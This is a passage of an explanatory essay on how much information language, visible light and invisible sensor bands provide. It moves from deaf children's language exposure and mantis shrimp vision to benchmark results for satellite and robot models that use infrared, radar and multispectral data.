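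*Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi, 2002) compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language relatively late. Some had learned to speak before they lost their hearing. Others had been born deaf and had little experience of any language in early childhood. The first group did well on tests of sign language grammar, and the second did poorly, despite many years of signing. Early experience of one language, even a spoken one, had prepared people to learn another.

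The effects go beyond grammar. In *Language and theory of mind*, Brenda Schick, Peter de Villiers and colleagues (2007) tested whether 176 deaf children aged about four to eight understood that other people can hold false beliefs. In a typical task, someone puts an object in one place, another person moves it without the first person seeing, and the child says where the first person will look. Deaf children with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Deaf children with hearing parents were significantly behind, even on tasks that required very little language.

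These groups differ in other ways too. Deaf children of deaf parents have usually inherited their deafness, whereas some deaf children of hearing parents lost their hearing through illnesses that can also affect the brain. A child without a language also misses most of the explanations, stories and schooling that other children get, so the studies can't fully separate the effects of missing language from the effects of missing what people teach through it.

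Children seem to need very little language to avoid such harm. A child in a very quiet home hears 6 million words by age five, which is only about 4.5 megabytes at 1 bit per character, yet Frank (2023) notes that such children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Hearing a tenth as many words as another child matters much less than hearing almost none.

People without a conventional language also show what the senses can teach on their own. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with gestures they had made up. These adults held jobs, earned money and got on with their neighbours, but they could not reliably match the exact number of objects in a set of more than three. Decades of seeing and handling objects had not given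 them this ability, which other people apparently gain by learning to count in words.

Their everyday competence supports LeCun's view that people learn a great deal about the physical world without words, and their difficulty with numbers supports Patel's view that the amount of sensory data isn't what makes people good at abstract thought. Neither case matches a model trained only on text, which has language but no senses. Even a deafblind child can touch and move, so we can't learn from human cases how far a learner could get on words alone.

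## What light outside human vision can tell a sensor

Children see only a narrow range of wavelengths. Satellites, cars and hospital scanners detect many others, so an AI system could learn from signals that no child can see. The size of this advantage depends on how much detail a sensor can get from each part of the spectrum, and how much of that detail visible light already provides. People often cite the share of the spectrum that humans miss, but almost nothing about the amount of information can be inferred from it.

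### The spectrum and the visible window

Radio waves, visible light and X-rays are all electromagnetic waves. They differ in wavelength, the distance from one crest to the next, and in frequency, the number of crests that pass per second. Frequency equals the speed of light divided by wavelength, so shorter waves have higher frequencies. The boundaries between the named ranges are conventions that vary between fields.

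| Range | Approximate wavelength | What a sensor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | over 1 metre | Position of large objects, from echoes |
| Microwaves | 1 metre to 1 millimetre | Distance and speed, movement behind walls |
| Infrared | 1 millimetre to 700 nanometres | Temperature, chemical make-up, health of plants |
| Visible light | 700 to 380 nanometres | Colour, texture, fine detail |
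| Ultraviolet | 380 to 10 nanometres | Markings on flowers and feathers |
| X-rays | 10 to 0.01 nanometres | Interiors of bodies and luggage |
| Gamma rays | under 0.01 nanometres | Radioactive material |

Humans can see light with wavelengths from roughly 380 to 700 nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. Other animals see different ranges. Birds, for example, can see ultraviolet light between 300 and 400 nm, according to *Visible spectrum*.

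Within its window, the human eye measures very little about wavelength. It has three types of cone, which absorb light best at 560, 530 and 425 nm, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*. A cone's signal depends only on how much light it absorbs. One type alone could not distinguish a dim light at its best wavelength from a brighter light at another, so the visual system has to compare types. For a surface, the signal of each cone type is roughly

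signal = sum over all wavelengths of (illumination × reflectance × sensitivity of the cone)

A surface's reflectance is the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. The eye reduces the reflectance curve to three sums, however complicated the curve is.

### The claim that people see 0.0035% of the spectrum

The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Visible Light* (2025) repeats the popular figure that visible light makes up about 0.0035% of the electromagnetic spectrum. The article doesn't give the end points or the scale used. One way to get this number is to count visible light as 400 to 750 nm and divide its frequency range by that of a spectrum that stops at 10¹⁹ hertz.

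But the spectrum has no natural upper end, and the scale doesn't have to be linear. The table shows how the share of the spectrum between 380 and 700 nm changes with the choice of upper end and scale.

| Scale | End points | Visible share |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, linear | 0 to 10¹⁹ hertz | 0.0036% |
| Frequency, linear | 0 to 10²⁰ hertz | 0.00036% |
| Wavelength, linear | 0 to 1 kilometre | 0.00000003% |
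| Frequency, logarithmic | 10⁶ to 10¹⁹ hertz | 2.0% |
| Frequency, logarithmic | 3 to 10¹⁹ hertz | 1.4% |

On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of frequency takes up the same space, and visible light covers a little less than one doubling. The range from 10⁶ to 10¹⁹ hertz comes from a chart in *Novel Perception* (Greenberg, 2020), which describes a headset for viewing invisible radiation. The starting point of 3 hertz comes from physics.info's *Electromagnetic Spectrum*.

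The wavelength at which sunlight peaks depends on how the spectrum is plotted. UNLV's *log representation* plots the spectrum of a perfect radiator at the Sun's temperature in three ways. The curve peaks at about 500 nm (blue-green) when it shows energy per unit of wavelength, at about 880 nm (infrared) when it shows energy per unit of frequency, and at about 640 nm (red) on a logarithmic scale.

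The linear frequency scale is especially misleading because 99% of a spectrum that stops at 10¹⁹ hertz lies above 10¹⁷ hertz, among the X-rays and gamma rays, and hardly any of that radiation reaches an animal on the ground. By contrast, a perfect radiator at the Sun's temperature emits almost 40% of its energy between 380 and 700 nm.

### What limits the information in a band

A spectral band is a range of wavelengths that a sensor reports as one number per pixel. A camera's output can carry at most

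points in the image × bands × bits per measurement × images per second

The number of bits per measurement depends on the noise, and some noise is unavoidable because light arrives in separate packets called photons. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons, the count varies by about 100, so the pixel can distinguish roughly 100 levels, or 6.6 bits. Collecting a hundred times as much light adds only 3.3 bits.

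Dividing the light among more bands leaves fewer photons for each. If the same 10,000 photons are spread over 100 bands, each band gets 100 photons, enough for a sensor to distinguish about 10 levels. The total rises to as much as 330 bits, but only if the bands vary independently, and neighbouring bands rarely do. Light of higher frequency also delivers fewer photons for the same amount of energy. At 10¹⁹ hertz, each photon has about 18,000 times the energy of a photon of green light, so there are about 1/18,000 as many.

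Bandwidth is the width of a range of frequencies. A radio transmitter with more bandwidth can send more bits per second, but this doesn't justify using the linear frequency scale for a camera. A camera measures average brightness, which changes slowly in most scenes, and doesn't receive a message encoded in the individual crests of the light. Bandwidth is more useful to a radar, which transmits its own signal. With a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz, a radar can separate objects whose distances from it differ by about 15 centimetres.

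The number of distinct points in an image depends on diffraction, the spreading of waves as they pass through an opening. For a round opening of diameter D and a wavelength λ, the smallest angle between two points that a sensor can separate is about

θ ≈ 1.22 λ / D

where θ is in radians. Through a lens 25 millimetres wide, green light at 550 nm can separate points 2.7 millimetres apart at a distance of 100 metres. Heat radiation at 10 micrometres, a wavelength about 18 times longer, can only separate points 4.9 centimetres apart. The heat image is 18 times coarser in both height and width, so it contains about 330 times fewer distinct points.

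Radar is coarser still. A car radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, and an antenna 10 centimetres wide resolves about 3 degrees. At 100 metres, that angle spans nearly 5 metres, so two cars in neighbouring lanes can blur into one. The radar may still separate them by distance or speed.

Heat cameras have fewer pixels than colour cameras, though the gap is usually smaller than diffraction would allow. *Multispectral and Thermal Imagery* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2026) gives typical sizes of 640 by 480 pixels for commercial heat cameras and 1,920 by 1,080 or more for colour cameras. At that size, a colour camera has almost seven times as many pixels and three bands instead of one, so its output could carry about 20 times as many bits at equal precision and frame rate.

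### More bands within visible light

A sensor can improve on the eye by dividing the visible range more finely. A hyperspectral image has dozens to hundreds of narrow bands per pixel. *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes* (Foster, Amano and colleagues, 2006) used a camera that recorded 33 bands between 400 and 720 nm, eleven times as many as a colour photograph.

Those 33 numbers are far from independent, because most surfaces have smooth reflectance curves. *Colour statistics of natural and man-made surfaces* reports that the curves rarely rise and fall more than once every 50 nm, and that 6 to 12 components describe them adequately. Each component is a fixed curve, and adding them in the right proportions approximates a given surface's reflectance.

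The number of components needed depends on how much error is acceptable. Three can roughly match many natural spectra. Hardeberg (2002), in *On the spectral dimensionality of object colours*, set a stricter standard and needed 23 for natural objects, 18 for a standard set of colour samples and 13 for oil-paint pigments. A hyperspectral camera therefore provides perhaps two to eight times as many useful numbers per point as the eye. The later components vary little from one surface to another, so each adds fewer bits than the first three.

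Two different spectra can produce the same three cone signals. Foster and colleagues measured how common such pairs, called metamers, are in 50 rural and urban scenes in Portugal. In each scene, they picked 3,000 pixels at random and compared all 4.5 million pairs, using a standard formula for the smallest colour difference that people notice. About 1 pair in 3,800 looked identical in scenes that were mostly vegetation, and about 1 in 2,700 in scenes that were mostly buildings, rock or bare ground. No two spectra recorded by the camera were identical, so all the pairs that looked identical were metamers.

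If a scene contained n equally common colours, two random points would match with a chance of 1 in n. The measured rates correspond to 2,700 to 3,800 such colours, or 11 to 12 bits per point. Three cone signals, including brightness, are therefore enough to tell almost any two random points apart.

Color matches matter more when someone has to decide whether two things that look the same are made of the same material. Foster and colleagues simulated a change from the bluish light of the sky to the yellowish light of a low sun. Between 1% and 10% of the pairs that matched in the first light did not match in the second, depending on how large a difference counted as a mismatch. These pairs made up only one in a million to one in 10,000 of all pairs.

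Surfaces that match in colour stop matching much more often under real daylight than when only the light's spectrum changes. Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, compared images of 18 outdoor scenes taken about 1 to 15 minutes apart. Of the pairs of surfaces that matched in the first image, 63% were noticeably different in the second, and 6% differed by at least four times the threshold for noticing. When Foster simulated the same scenes and changed only the spectrum of the light, the figures were 26% and 0.016%. Most of the extra mismatches came from moving shadows and the changing angle of the sun. These changes also affect a camera with 33 bands, so extra bands alone won't make it reliable at recognising materials.

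### Quantities that visible light does not reveal directly

Light outside the visible range can give a sensor information that it couldn't get by dividing visible light more finely, such as the temperature of objects. Objects near room temperature emit infrared radiation, most strongly at a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. Skin at 33°C emits about a fifth more radiation in total than a wall at 20°C, so a heat camera can pick out a person in complete darkness. Gallagher and Oughton note that the contrast fades around dawn and dusk, when objects and their surroundings reach similar temperatures.

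In trials of the headset that Greenberg describes, a heat camera distinguished a covered ice pack from a covered hot sandwich. Heat can also show what happened earlier. In the same trials, the warmth left on a keypad indicated which keys someone had pressed.

Infrared also reveals chemical make-up, because molecules absorb the particular wavelengths that make their bonds vibrate. Greenberg lists uses such as telling oil from water, measuring moisture and identifying gases. NNSA describes devices that compare a measurement against a stored library of more than 10,000 chemicals.

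Near infrared, just beyond red, is useful for finding plants. Healthy leaves absorb red light but reflect near infrared strongly, so a simple index separates them from most other green things:

vegetation index = (near infrared − red) / (near infrared + red)

For example, a leaf that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light scores 0.82. A green plastic leaf that reflects 10% of near-infrared and 8% of red scores 0.11, even if the two look alike. Greenberg's team used this index to tell a living plant from an artificial one. They also distinguished two white T-shirts washed with different detergents.

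Radar measures distance and speed by sending out radio waves and receiving their echoes. An echo that returns after a microsecond comes from an object 150 metres away. If the object is approaching, the echo comes back at a higher frequency, and the size of the shift gives the speed. A car approaching a 77-gigahertz radar at 30 metres per second shifts the echo by about 15,400 hertz. A camera can only estimate distance and speed indirectly, for example from how quickly the car grows in the image.

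Microwaves and Wi-Fi signals pass through many walls. Greenberg cites research that used them to detect people's posture, walk, breathing and heartbeat from the other side. Greenberg's demonstration instead used a depth camera for posture and a wristband for heart rate, so it tested the display but not the sensing through walls.

X-rays pass through soft tissue more easily than through bone, so they can show the inside of the body as shadows. Each point in the image shows only how much the X-rays were weakened along one line, so a thick layer of soft material can look the same as a thin layer of dense material. A CT scanner tells them apart by taking X-rays from many angles. Gamma rays can reveal radioactive material, and a group of detectors can estimate its direction by comparing their readings.

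Not everything in such an image is new to someone who already has a colour photograph. The outline of a car, for instance, appears in both. The new information is whatever remains unpredictable:

new information = H(heat image | colour image)

The information a heat camera adds to a colour camera is the entropy that remains in the heat image once the colour image is known. Researchers at the University of Utah, led by Rajesh Menon and Emma Wadsworth, trained a neural network on about 75,000 pairs of heat and colour images to predict the heat image from the colour one. It could draw the outlines of trees and cars at night from colour variations too slight for people to notice. But it could not recover temperatures, and it sometimes left out pedestrians and cyclists who were clear in the real heat images. A person in the dark takes up only a few pixels, so a heat camera can add safety-critical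 information in few bits.

### The mantis shrimp

Some species of mantis shrimp, a predatory crustacean, have 12 types of colour receptor, eight for the wavelengths that people see and four for ultraviolet. *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins* describes this number as unmatched among known animals. If more bands always meant better vision, these species should see colour better than any other animal.

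Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested the colour vision of mantis shrimp in *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014). Yong (2014) describes the method in *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*. Each animal faced two optical fibres showing different colours and received food if it attacked the right one. Thoen then made the second colour more like the first until the animal could no longer tell them apart.

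The mantis shrimps needed a difference of 15 to 25 nm to tell two wavelengths apart. Humans need 1 to 8 nm and honeybees 5 to 20 nm, according to the comparison in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* (Wang and Marshall, 2025). At those thresholds, a mantis shrimp could distinguish about 17 to 28 pure colours between 300 and 720 nm, and a person could distinguish 40 to 320 across a narrower range.

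Thoen's team suggested that the mantis shrimp's brain might match the whole pattern of 12 receptor signals against a stored table, much as software classifies satellite images, rather than comparing receptors with each other as other animals do. Justin Marshall, who led the study, told Yong that this could be faster because it skips intermediate processing, which would suit an animal that catches prey with extremely quick strikes. He acknowledged that the team did not fully understand the system.

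Later experiments show that a stored table can't be the whole explanation. *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022) reports that mantis shrimps could distinguish pale colours from grey, and did slightly better with pale colours than with strong ones. An animal relying only on a stored table should confuse pale colours with grey, since both activate all the receptors in similar proportions.

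Wang and Marshall then trained mantis shrimps to pick a coloured cable tie over two grey ones, and tested them under tinted light. Under red light, a grey object reflects mostly red, so an animal that relied only on its most active receptors should mistake it for a red one. The animals still chose correctly under red and green light, though they struggled under blue. Wang and Marshall conclude that mantis shrimps both compare signals from their receptors and recognise patterns.

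The poor colour discrimination of mantis shrimp remains unexplained, but their extra receptors probably provide less information than one might expect from having 12 types. Streets and colleagues note that about four types are enough to decode almost all the colour information on Earth if an animal compares their signals. This fits with natural spectra being smooth, because a few components account for most of the variation in them. The remaining components can help an animal or program identify particular materials, but only if it uses them.

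### How instruments show invisible light to people

Instruments let people use invisible light with the receptors they already have. They measure the light and display the result in false colour, by assigning visible colours to the measurements. A heat camera usually produces one number per pixel, which a scale from dark blue to white can show with little loss. Satellite images often show near infrared as red, red as green, and green as blue, which makes healthy vegetation bright red.

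A screen has only three colour channels, so it loses information when it shows more than three bands at once. The camera in the 2006 study recorded 33 bands at 12 bits each, or 396 bits per pixel, while an ordinary screen shows 24 bits per pixel. Much of the difference is redundant, but some of it helps distinguish materials. Two surfaces that differ only in the missing bands will look identical on the screen, which makes them metamers for that display.

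Combining all the bands into the three components with the most variation preserves more of the overall image, but can hide rare things. A gas leak that covers ten pixels out of a million adds almost nothing to the total variation, so it may not appear in any of the three components.

Greenberg's headset has a mode that shows the bands one after another. The viewer sees every band, but showing 33 bands for one second each takes more than half a minute, and the viewer has to remember how each spot changed. Another mode compares each pixel's full spectrum with a stored signature, such as that of face paint, and colours the places that match. This works well for a known target, but the viewer sees only the matches, so it will not reveal materials that nobody thought to look for.

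## What models gain from infrared, radar and other invisible signals

Unlike a person looking at a screen, a neural network can take in every band that a sensor records. The extra bands help most when the answer depends on something that colour doesn't show, such as the edge of a flood or which of two cans is cold. Otherwise they often add little, and a model trained on ordinary photographs can get worse when given the extra bands. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether they make a model better at reasoning in general.

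### How a model learns from many sensors

Most of the evidence comes from satellites, which repeatedly record the same places in many bands. The European Sentinel-2 satellites measure 13 bands of visible and infrared light. Sentinel-1 sends out microwaves and forms an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud.

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that combines both with images from the American Landsat satellites. During training, the model receives up to 103 images of a patch of land 1.28 kilometres wide, taken over about a year, and summarises them as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square. A small second network then reconstructs a withheld image using only the 64 numbers, the date and details such as the satellite's viewing angle. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the error in the reconstruction.

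Some of the targets come from sources the model never receives as input, including laser measurements of tree height, monthly rainfall and variations in gravity. Predicting these requires a summary that captures more than how the ground looks. The model is also trained to produce the same summary when some images are missing, and to match its summaries with text about the same places.

The training data contained 3.05 billion images from about 1.1% of the Earth's land. Brown and colleagues tested the model on 15 mapping tasks, such as identifying crops, with at most a few hundred labelled examples per category. Its errors were about 24% smaller on average than those of the next-best method, but the advantage fell to 4% with one example per category. These figures don't show how much the invisible bands contributed, because they compare whole systems and several of the competing methods also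 received images from the same satellites.

TerraMind, a model from IBM, the European Space Agency and other partners, works more like a language model. In *TerraMind*, Jakubik, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained software that turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into one token from a vocabulary of about 16,000. At 16 bits per measurement, a patch with 12 bands takes up 49,152 bits, about 3,500 times more than the 14 bits its token takes up. This compression loses fine detail, so the model also receives some of the original pixels. During training, the model predicts hidden tokens from visible ones, often from a different sensor. For example, it might predict a radar image from a colour one.

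Jakubik and colleagues trained TerraMind on 500 billion tokens from about 9 million locations and dates. Each image has about 256 patches, so even counting eight kinds of token and six kinds of pixel input, the model must have processed the same data more than a dozen times.

### Colour alone against all bands

*EuroSAT* (2017), an early comparison of infrared with ordinary colour, was a weak test of whether infrared helps. It used 27,000 Sentinel-2 images in ten categories, such as forest, river and highway. A network identified 98.57% of the images correctly from ordinary colour, and did less well with two combinations that included infrared. However, the network had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs, so it had practice with red, green and blue but none with infrared. The task was also too easy to reveal much, since colour alone left room for an improvement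 of only 1.4 points.

Newer tests separate the value of the extra bands from the effect of earlier training. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models with the same software. They left each model's weights unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, first with only the colour bands and then with all the bands. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four sets of satellite images, calculated from their results.

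| Model | What it had learned from | Colour only | All bands | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each band | nothing | 46.4 | 62.0 | +15.6 |
| Random filters | nothing | 53.7 | 65.5 | +11.8 |
| ResNet-50 | photographs | 70.0 | 67.9 | −2.1 |
| DINOv3 | photographs from the web | 75.0 | 69.7 | −5.3 |
| DINOv3-SAT | colour satellite images | 75.8 | 72.9 | −2.9 |
| DOFA large | many satellite sensors | 75.8 | 74.0 | −1.8 |
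| Clay | many satellite sensors | 73.4 | 76.6 | +3.2 |
| TerraMind large | many satellite sensors | 74.0 | 77.6 | +3.6 |

The top two rows show that the bands contain a lot of relevant information. Both methods improved by more than ten points, and neither had earlier training that could favour colour. But 49 of the 53 models trained on photographs got worse, by a median of 2 points. Their first layer has weights for three channels, and Lehmann and colleagues reused those weights for the extra channels, so the models processed infrared as if it were another colour.

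Earlier training can also exaggerate the benefit. OlmoEarth, a family of models trained on many bands, gained 5.1 to 12.9 points from the extra bands, but a model always trained with infrared is at a disadvantage when tested without it. Comparing the best model of each kind is fairer. The best OlmoEarth model scored 78.4 with all bands, and DINOv3-SAT, the best with colour alone, scored 75.8. The extra bands therefore add perhaps 2 or 3 points on these tasks once a model is good at interpreting images. Learning from many images adds more, since random filters with all the bands scored 10 points below DINOv3-SAT with only the three colour bands.

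The averages combine tasks with very different results. Lehmann and colleagues also had models draw maps, and scored each one by dividing the area that both it and the true map mark by the area that either marks. On flood maps, SwinV2, a strong model trained on photographs, scored 77.9 from colour, while OlmoEarth scored 88.8 with all bands. Water absorbs infrared strongly, so a muddy flood that resembles bare soil in colour looks almost black in infrared. On detailed aerial and satellite photographs, where shapes matter more than spectra, the best models trained for satellite work scored 1.5 to 4 points below the best general models.

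In *GEO-Bench-2*, Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of each model for each task, which lets a model adapt to its input. They then repeated the training with the satellite models restricted to colour. Results generally fell, by far the most for maps of burnt land, possibly because some burn scars don't show in colour at all. On burn scars and crops, models with all the bands beat models with only colour by up to 10%. Yet some large models trained on photographs scored close to the best models, even on tasks the researchers had selected because the extra bands mattered.

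Adding bands can worsen a model's results, even when it was trained to use them. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) compares versions of a model that links satellite images to text. The version with ten bands did best overall, while the one with all twelve did worse than the colour-only version on some tasks. The two extra bands have pixels 60 metres wide, much coarser than the others, and may not line up well with them.

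Models that answer questions in words show a similar pattern. *BigEarthNet.txt* (2026) reports that InternVL, a general model for images and text, did worse at every type of task when it was further trained on only the colour bands of satellite images. The tasks included writing captions, answering yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and locating objects.

A general model can also use extra bands without further training. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) describes turning the bands into pictures and giving them to Google's Gemini 2.5 alongside the colour image. In one example, the model classified a river as forest from the colour image alone, but classified it correctly when it also received a picture that highlights water.

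Extra spectral bands can add little when a model is asked to reason step by step. *Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data for Multi-Modal Models with Guided Inputs and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how well a general model labels land cover, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. With colour images alone, the model scored 0.410. Adding the bands raised this to 0.479. Step-by-step reasoning without them raised it to 0.529, so the model had evidently been missing a lot that was visible in the colour images. Using both gave 0.534.

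### Adding radar to optical images

Radar measures something quite different from reflected sunlight. *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (2025) explains that radar echoes depend on the roughness of a surface. Jakubik and colleagues compared the maps TerraMind made from radar, from Sentinel-2's visible and infrared images, and from both together. They scored these maps with the same measure of overlap used for the flood maps.

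| Task | Radar only | Visible and infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops in France | 20.0 | 40.2 | 40.5 |
| Floods | 80.4 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Crops in South Sudan | 24.5 | 50.9 | 55.8 |

Radar added almost 5 points in South Sudan but almost nothing in France. Simumba and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models. Adding radar made the French crop maps worse for all three but improved their estimates of the weight of trees in Finnish forests. The results for land cover were mixed, and Simumba's team considers the overall effect inconclusive.

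Brown and colleagues trained AlphaEarth first on optical images, then added radar, laser height measurements, climate and elevation data, and finally land-cover labels and text. The model did best on 11 of the 15 tasks when it was trained on everything, although each addition generally helped less than the one before. For mapping oil palm plantations, the best combination was optical images, radar and laser heights, which reveal the structure beneath the treetops. The optical images already included infrared, so no version of the model was trained on visible light alone.

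A model's score can improve without new information. Jakubik and colleagues had TerraMind generate a land-use map from a radar image, then use both to find water. The score for water rose from 68.0 to 72.3, even though everything the map showed about the scene came from the radar image or the model's weights. Some of the benefit of adding a real sensor could likewise come from presenting information in a form that is easier to use.

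### Heat images with texture

A robot or car that relies on a heat camera at night has trouble recognising what it sees, because heat images look blurred and flat. At each wavelength, the radiation from a surface is

signal = e × B(T) + (1 − e) × X

Here e is the emissivity, the share of the maximum possible heat radiation that the surface emits. B(T) is that maximum at temperature T, and X is the radiation that reaches the surface from its surroundings. The reflected part of X carries the texture, the light and shade that reveal an object's shape. A surface with an emissivity of 0.95 reflects only 5% of X, so its own radiation hides the texture. If everything in a room has the same temperature, X equals B(T) and the signal is B(T) whatever the material, so a chair looks the same as the wall behind it.

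HADAR, short for heat-assisted detection and ranging, recovers the missing texture from a hyperspectral heat image. It uses many bands because one isn't enough to separate temperature, emissivity and texture. The temperature must be the same in every band, and the emissivity must follow the curve of a known material, so software looks for the combination that best fits the measurements. *Why are thermal images blurry* (2023) describes displaying the result with material as hue, temperature as saturation and texture as brightness.

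In the original 2023 *Nature* paper, Fanglin Bao and colleagues used these images to estimate distances at night. The estimates were better than those from ordinary heat images and about as accurate as those from pairs of colour images in daylight.

The recovered texture also lets software trained on photographs work in the dark. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) tests a related method called TAG on faces. Standard vision software could fit a mesh of 468 points to a face in TAG's images and recognise expressions such as happiness and sadness. On ordinary heat images of the same faces, the software misplaced the mesh or could not fit it.

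HADAR ignores the radiation that the air absorbs and emits between the object and the camera, according to *Absorption-Based, Passive Range Imaging from Hyperspectral Thermal Measurements* (2023). Hyperspectral heat cameras suffer from noise, shifts in wavelength and bands that fail entirely. *HADAR-Based Thermal Infrared Hyperspectral Image Restoration* (2026) proposes repairing their images by splitting them into temperature, emissivity and texture, then recalculating what the camera should have recorded.

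### Radar images that resemble lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives robots a much more detailed three-dimensional view than radar does. *Enabling Visual Recognition at Radio Frequency* (2024) introduces PanoRadar, which narrows the gap by spinning a small radar chip around a vertical axis. The chip takes measurements from many positions, and software combines them as if they came from one large ring of antennas. At 77 gigahertz, antennas spread over 1.6 centimetres can distinguish objects about 17 degrees apart, but sweeping them across 10 centimetres improves this to about 3 degrees.

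This method requires a very accurate position for each antenna, even when the robot carrying it is moving. *3D Occupancy-Language Fields from mmWave Radar* (2026), which reuses the method, describes estimating the robot's movement from the radar measurements themselves.

PanoRadar spins its radar, which sharpens the image horizontally but leaves it coarse vertically. A neural network trained on radar measurements paired with lidar images of the same places fills in the missing detail. PanoRadar's designers tested it in 12 buildings and describe its resolution as comparable to that of a 64-beam lidar that costs about $9,000, and good enough to detect people and objects and to label walls, floors and stairs.

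Some of that detail must come from training. A network that has learned how corridors usually look can draw a smooth wall from patchy echoes. The wall will usually be right, but the network might also smooth over something unusual, and a resolution figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

### A robot with infrared, radar and microphones

In *OmniVLA*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm with three kinds of invisible signal. The robot had to use an infrared camera to pick out a cold drink, radar to find and open the closed box that contained an object, and six microphones to find and uncover a phone ringing under clothes. An ordinary camera can't show which drink is cold, which box contains the object or where the phone is.

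Guo and colleagues started from a robot model trained on colour images. Their software first turns each sensor's readings into a picture. A language model then selects the objects that matter for the task, and a second program finds those objects' outlines in the colour image. The software paints the sensor readings inside the outlines, so the robot model receives an image that looks mostly like an ordinary photograph but with cans, for example, coloured by temperature.

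The robot succeeded in 25% of attempts with the camera alone, though some of those successes were presumably lucky guesses. It succeeded in 56% with unprocessed sensor pictures and 84% with the painted images. The sensors added 31 points, and presenting their readings in a familiar form added another 28. With the painted images, the robot also needed only half as much training data to match its result with the unprocessed ones.

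### Spectra of stars and galaxies

Astronomers often get most of their information from light divided into many bands. A star's spectrum indicates its temperature and chemical make-up, and a galaxy's shows how fast it is receding. *AION-1* (2025) introduces models with 300 million to 3.1 billion parameters, trained on images, spectra and catalogue numbers from five surveys of the sky. Like TerraMind, they learn by predicting hidden tokens.

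One such model, with its weights fixed, can estimate properties of stars and galaxies, classify galaxies by shape, find similar objects and sharpen a coarse spectrum. This shows that a single model can use data from very different instruments, at least in astronomy, but not how well it would have done with visible images alone.

### How much of an archive is new

Scientific archives are much larger than collections of text. The training text for Llama 3.1 would take up about 63 terabytes. NASA's archive of Earth observations holds more than 100,000 terabytes, about 1,600 times as much. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, whose camera covers bands from the near ultraviolet to the near infrared, produces about 20 terabytes of images a night, so in four nights it produces more data than Llama 3.1's training text.

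AlphaEarth's training data takes up about 6,800 terabytes, partly because it includes duplicate copies and stores every source on the same 10-metre grid. A measurement from Landsat's thermal band covers a square 100 metres wide, so it fills about 100 grid squares. The rainfall data comes in cells 11 kilometres wide, so a single value can fill all 16,384 squares in a patch of land.

Repeated views account for much of the rest. A Sentinel-2 satellite passes over each place about every five days, and most fields look much the same as they did on the previous pass. AlphaEarth summarises up to about 520 measurements a year for each 10-metre square, or roughly 1,000 bytes, in 64 bytes. The summary leaves out details, but maps made from it are still better than those made with competing methods.

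The Rubin Observatory plans to photograph each part of its main survey area about 800 times in ten years. For a star that never changes, averaging 800 images reduces the noise by a factor of √800, or about 28. That adds log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits, to the measurement of the star's brightness, but takes 800 times the storage of a single image. Repeated images are far more useful for studying things that move or change, such as asteroids and exploding stars.

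Repeated views of the ground can also be useful, because crops that look alike in June may ripen at different times. When Simumba and colleagues gave models images from a single date instead of up to seven, results dropped substantially on some tasks, including crop mapping. But on some of Brown and colleagues' tasks, accuracy stopped improving with more images somewhere between 100 million and a billion.

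Nobody seems to have measured the entropy of a whole archive, so the share of new information is unknown. The amount a model receives also depends on the level of detail. TerraMind's 500 billion tokens, at 14 bits each, come to 0.9 terabytes, including repeats, while the training text for Llama 3.1 has an entropy of about 7 terabytes, at 3.7 bits per token. A model trained on a compressed version of an archive may therefore receive less information than a language model does, even when the archive takes up far more storage than the text.

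### Whether invisible bands improve general reasoning

All of these results come from tests on the kinds of scene that the sensors recorded. None of the experiments measures whether a model that maps floods better with infrared has also learned something general about water, heat or materials, which could help it answer a physics question or interpret an ordinary photograph.

AlphaEarth provides the best evidence that such transfer is possible. The model was trained to predict laser height measurements and climate data but did not take them as input. Adding these targets improved the maps it made from satellite images alone. Learning to predict one signal apparently helped the model extract more information from another, though the benefit was still in mapping the Earth.

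Training on many sensors might also make a model better at reading plain colour images. DOFA large had the best average rank in Lehmann and colleagues' colour-only tests, but its average score was slightly lower than DINOv3's, at 76.5 against 76.8. DINOv3-SAT, which was trained only on colour satellite images, scored 76.7. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

There are also reasons to expect little transfer. People who are blind from birth reason as well as others, so extra bands of light are unlikely to be essential. Much of what infrared could teach is also available elsewhere. A language model can read that water absorbs infrared, and ordinary video shows steam rising from a hot pan. In the land-cover test with step-by-step reasoning, better use of the colour image helped more than extra bands did. But nobody has trained a large general model on invisible bands from the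 start, so the lack of evidence for a benefit may only reflect a lack of attempts.

Researchers could settle the question by training four versions of one model from random weights, using the same text, scenes and training compute, and varying only the images.

| Version | Images in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Baseline |
| 2 | Colour, infrared and radar of the same scenes | Measures the effect of the invisible bands |
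| 3 | Colour, plus an equal amount of additional colour images | Checks whether any extra data would help as much |
| 4 | Colour, with infrared and radar from unrelated scenes | Checks whether the bands help only by adding variety |

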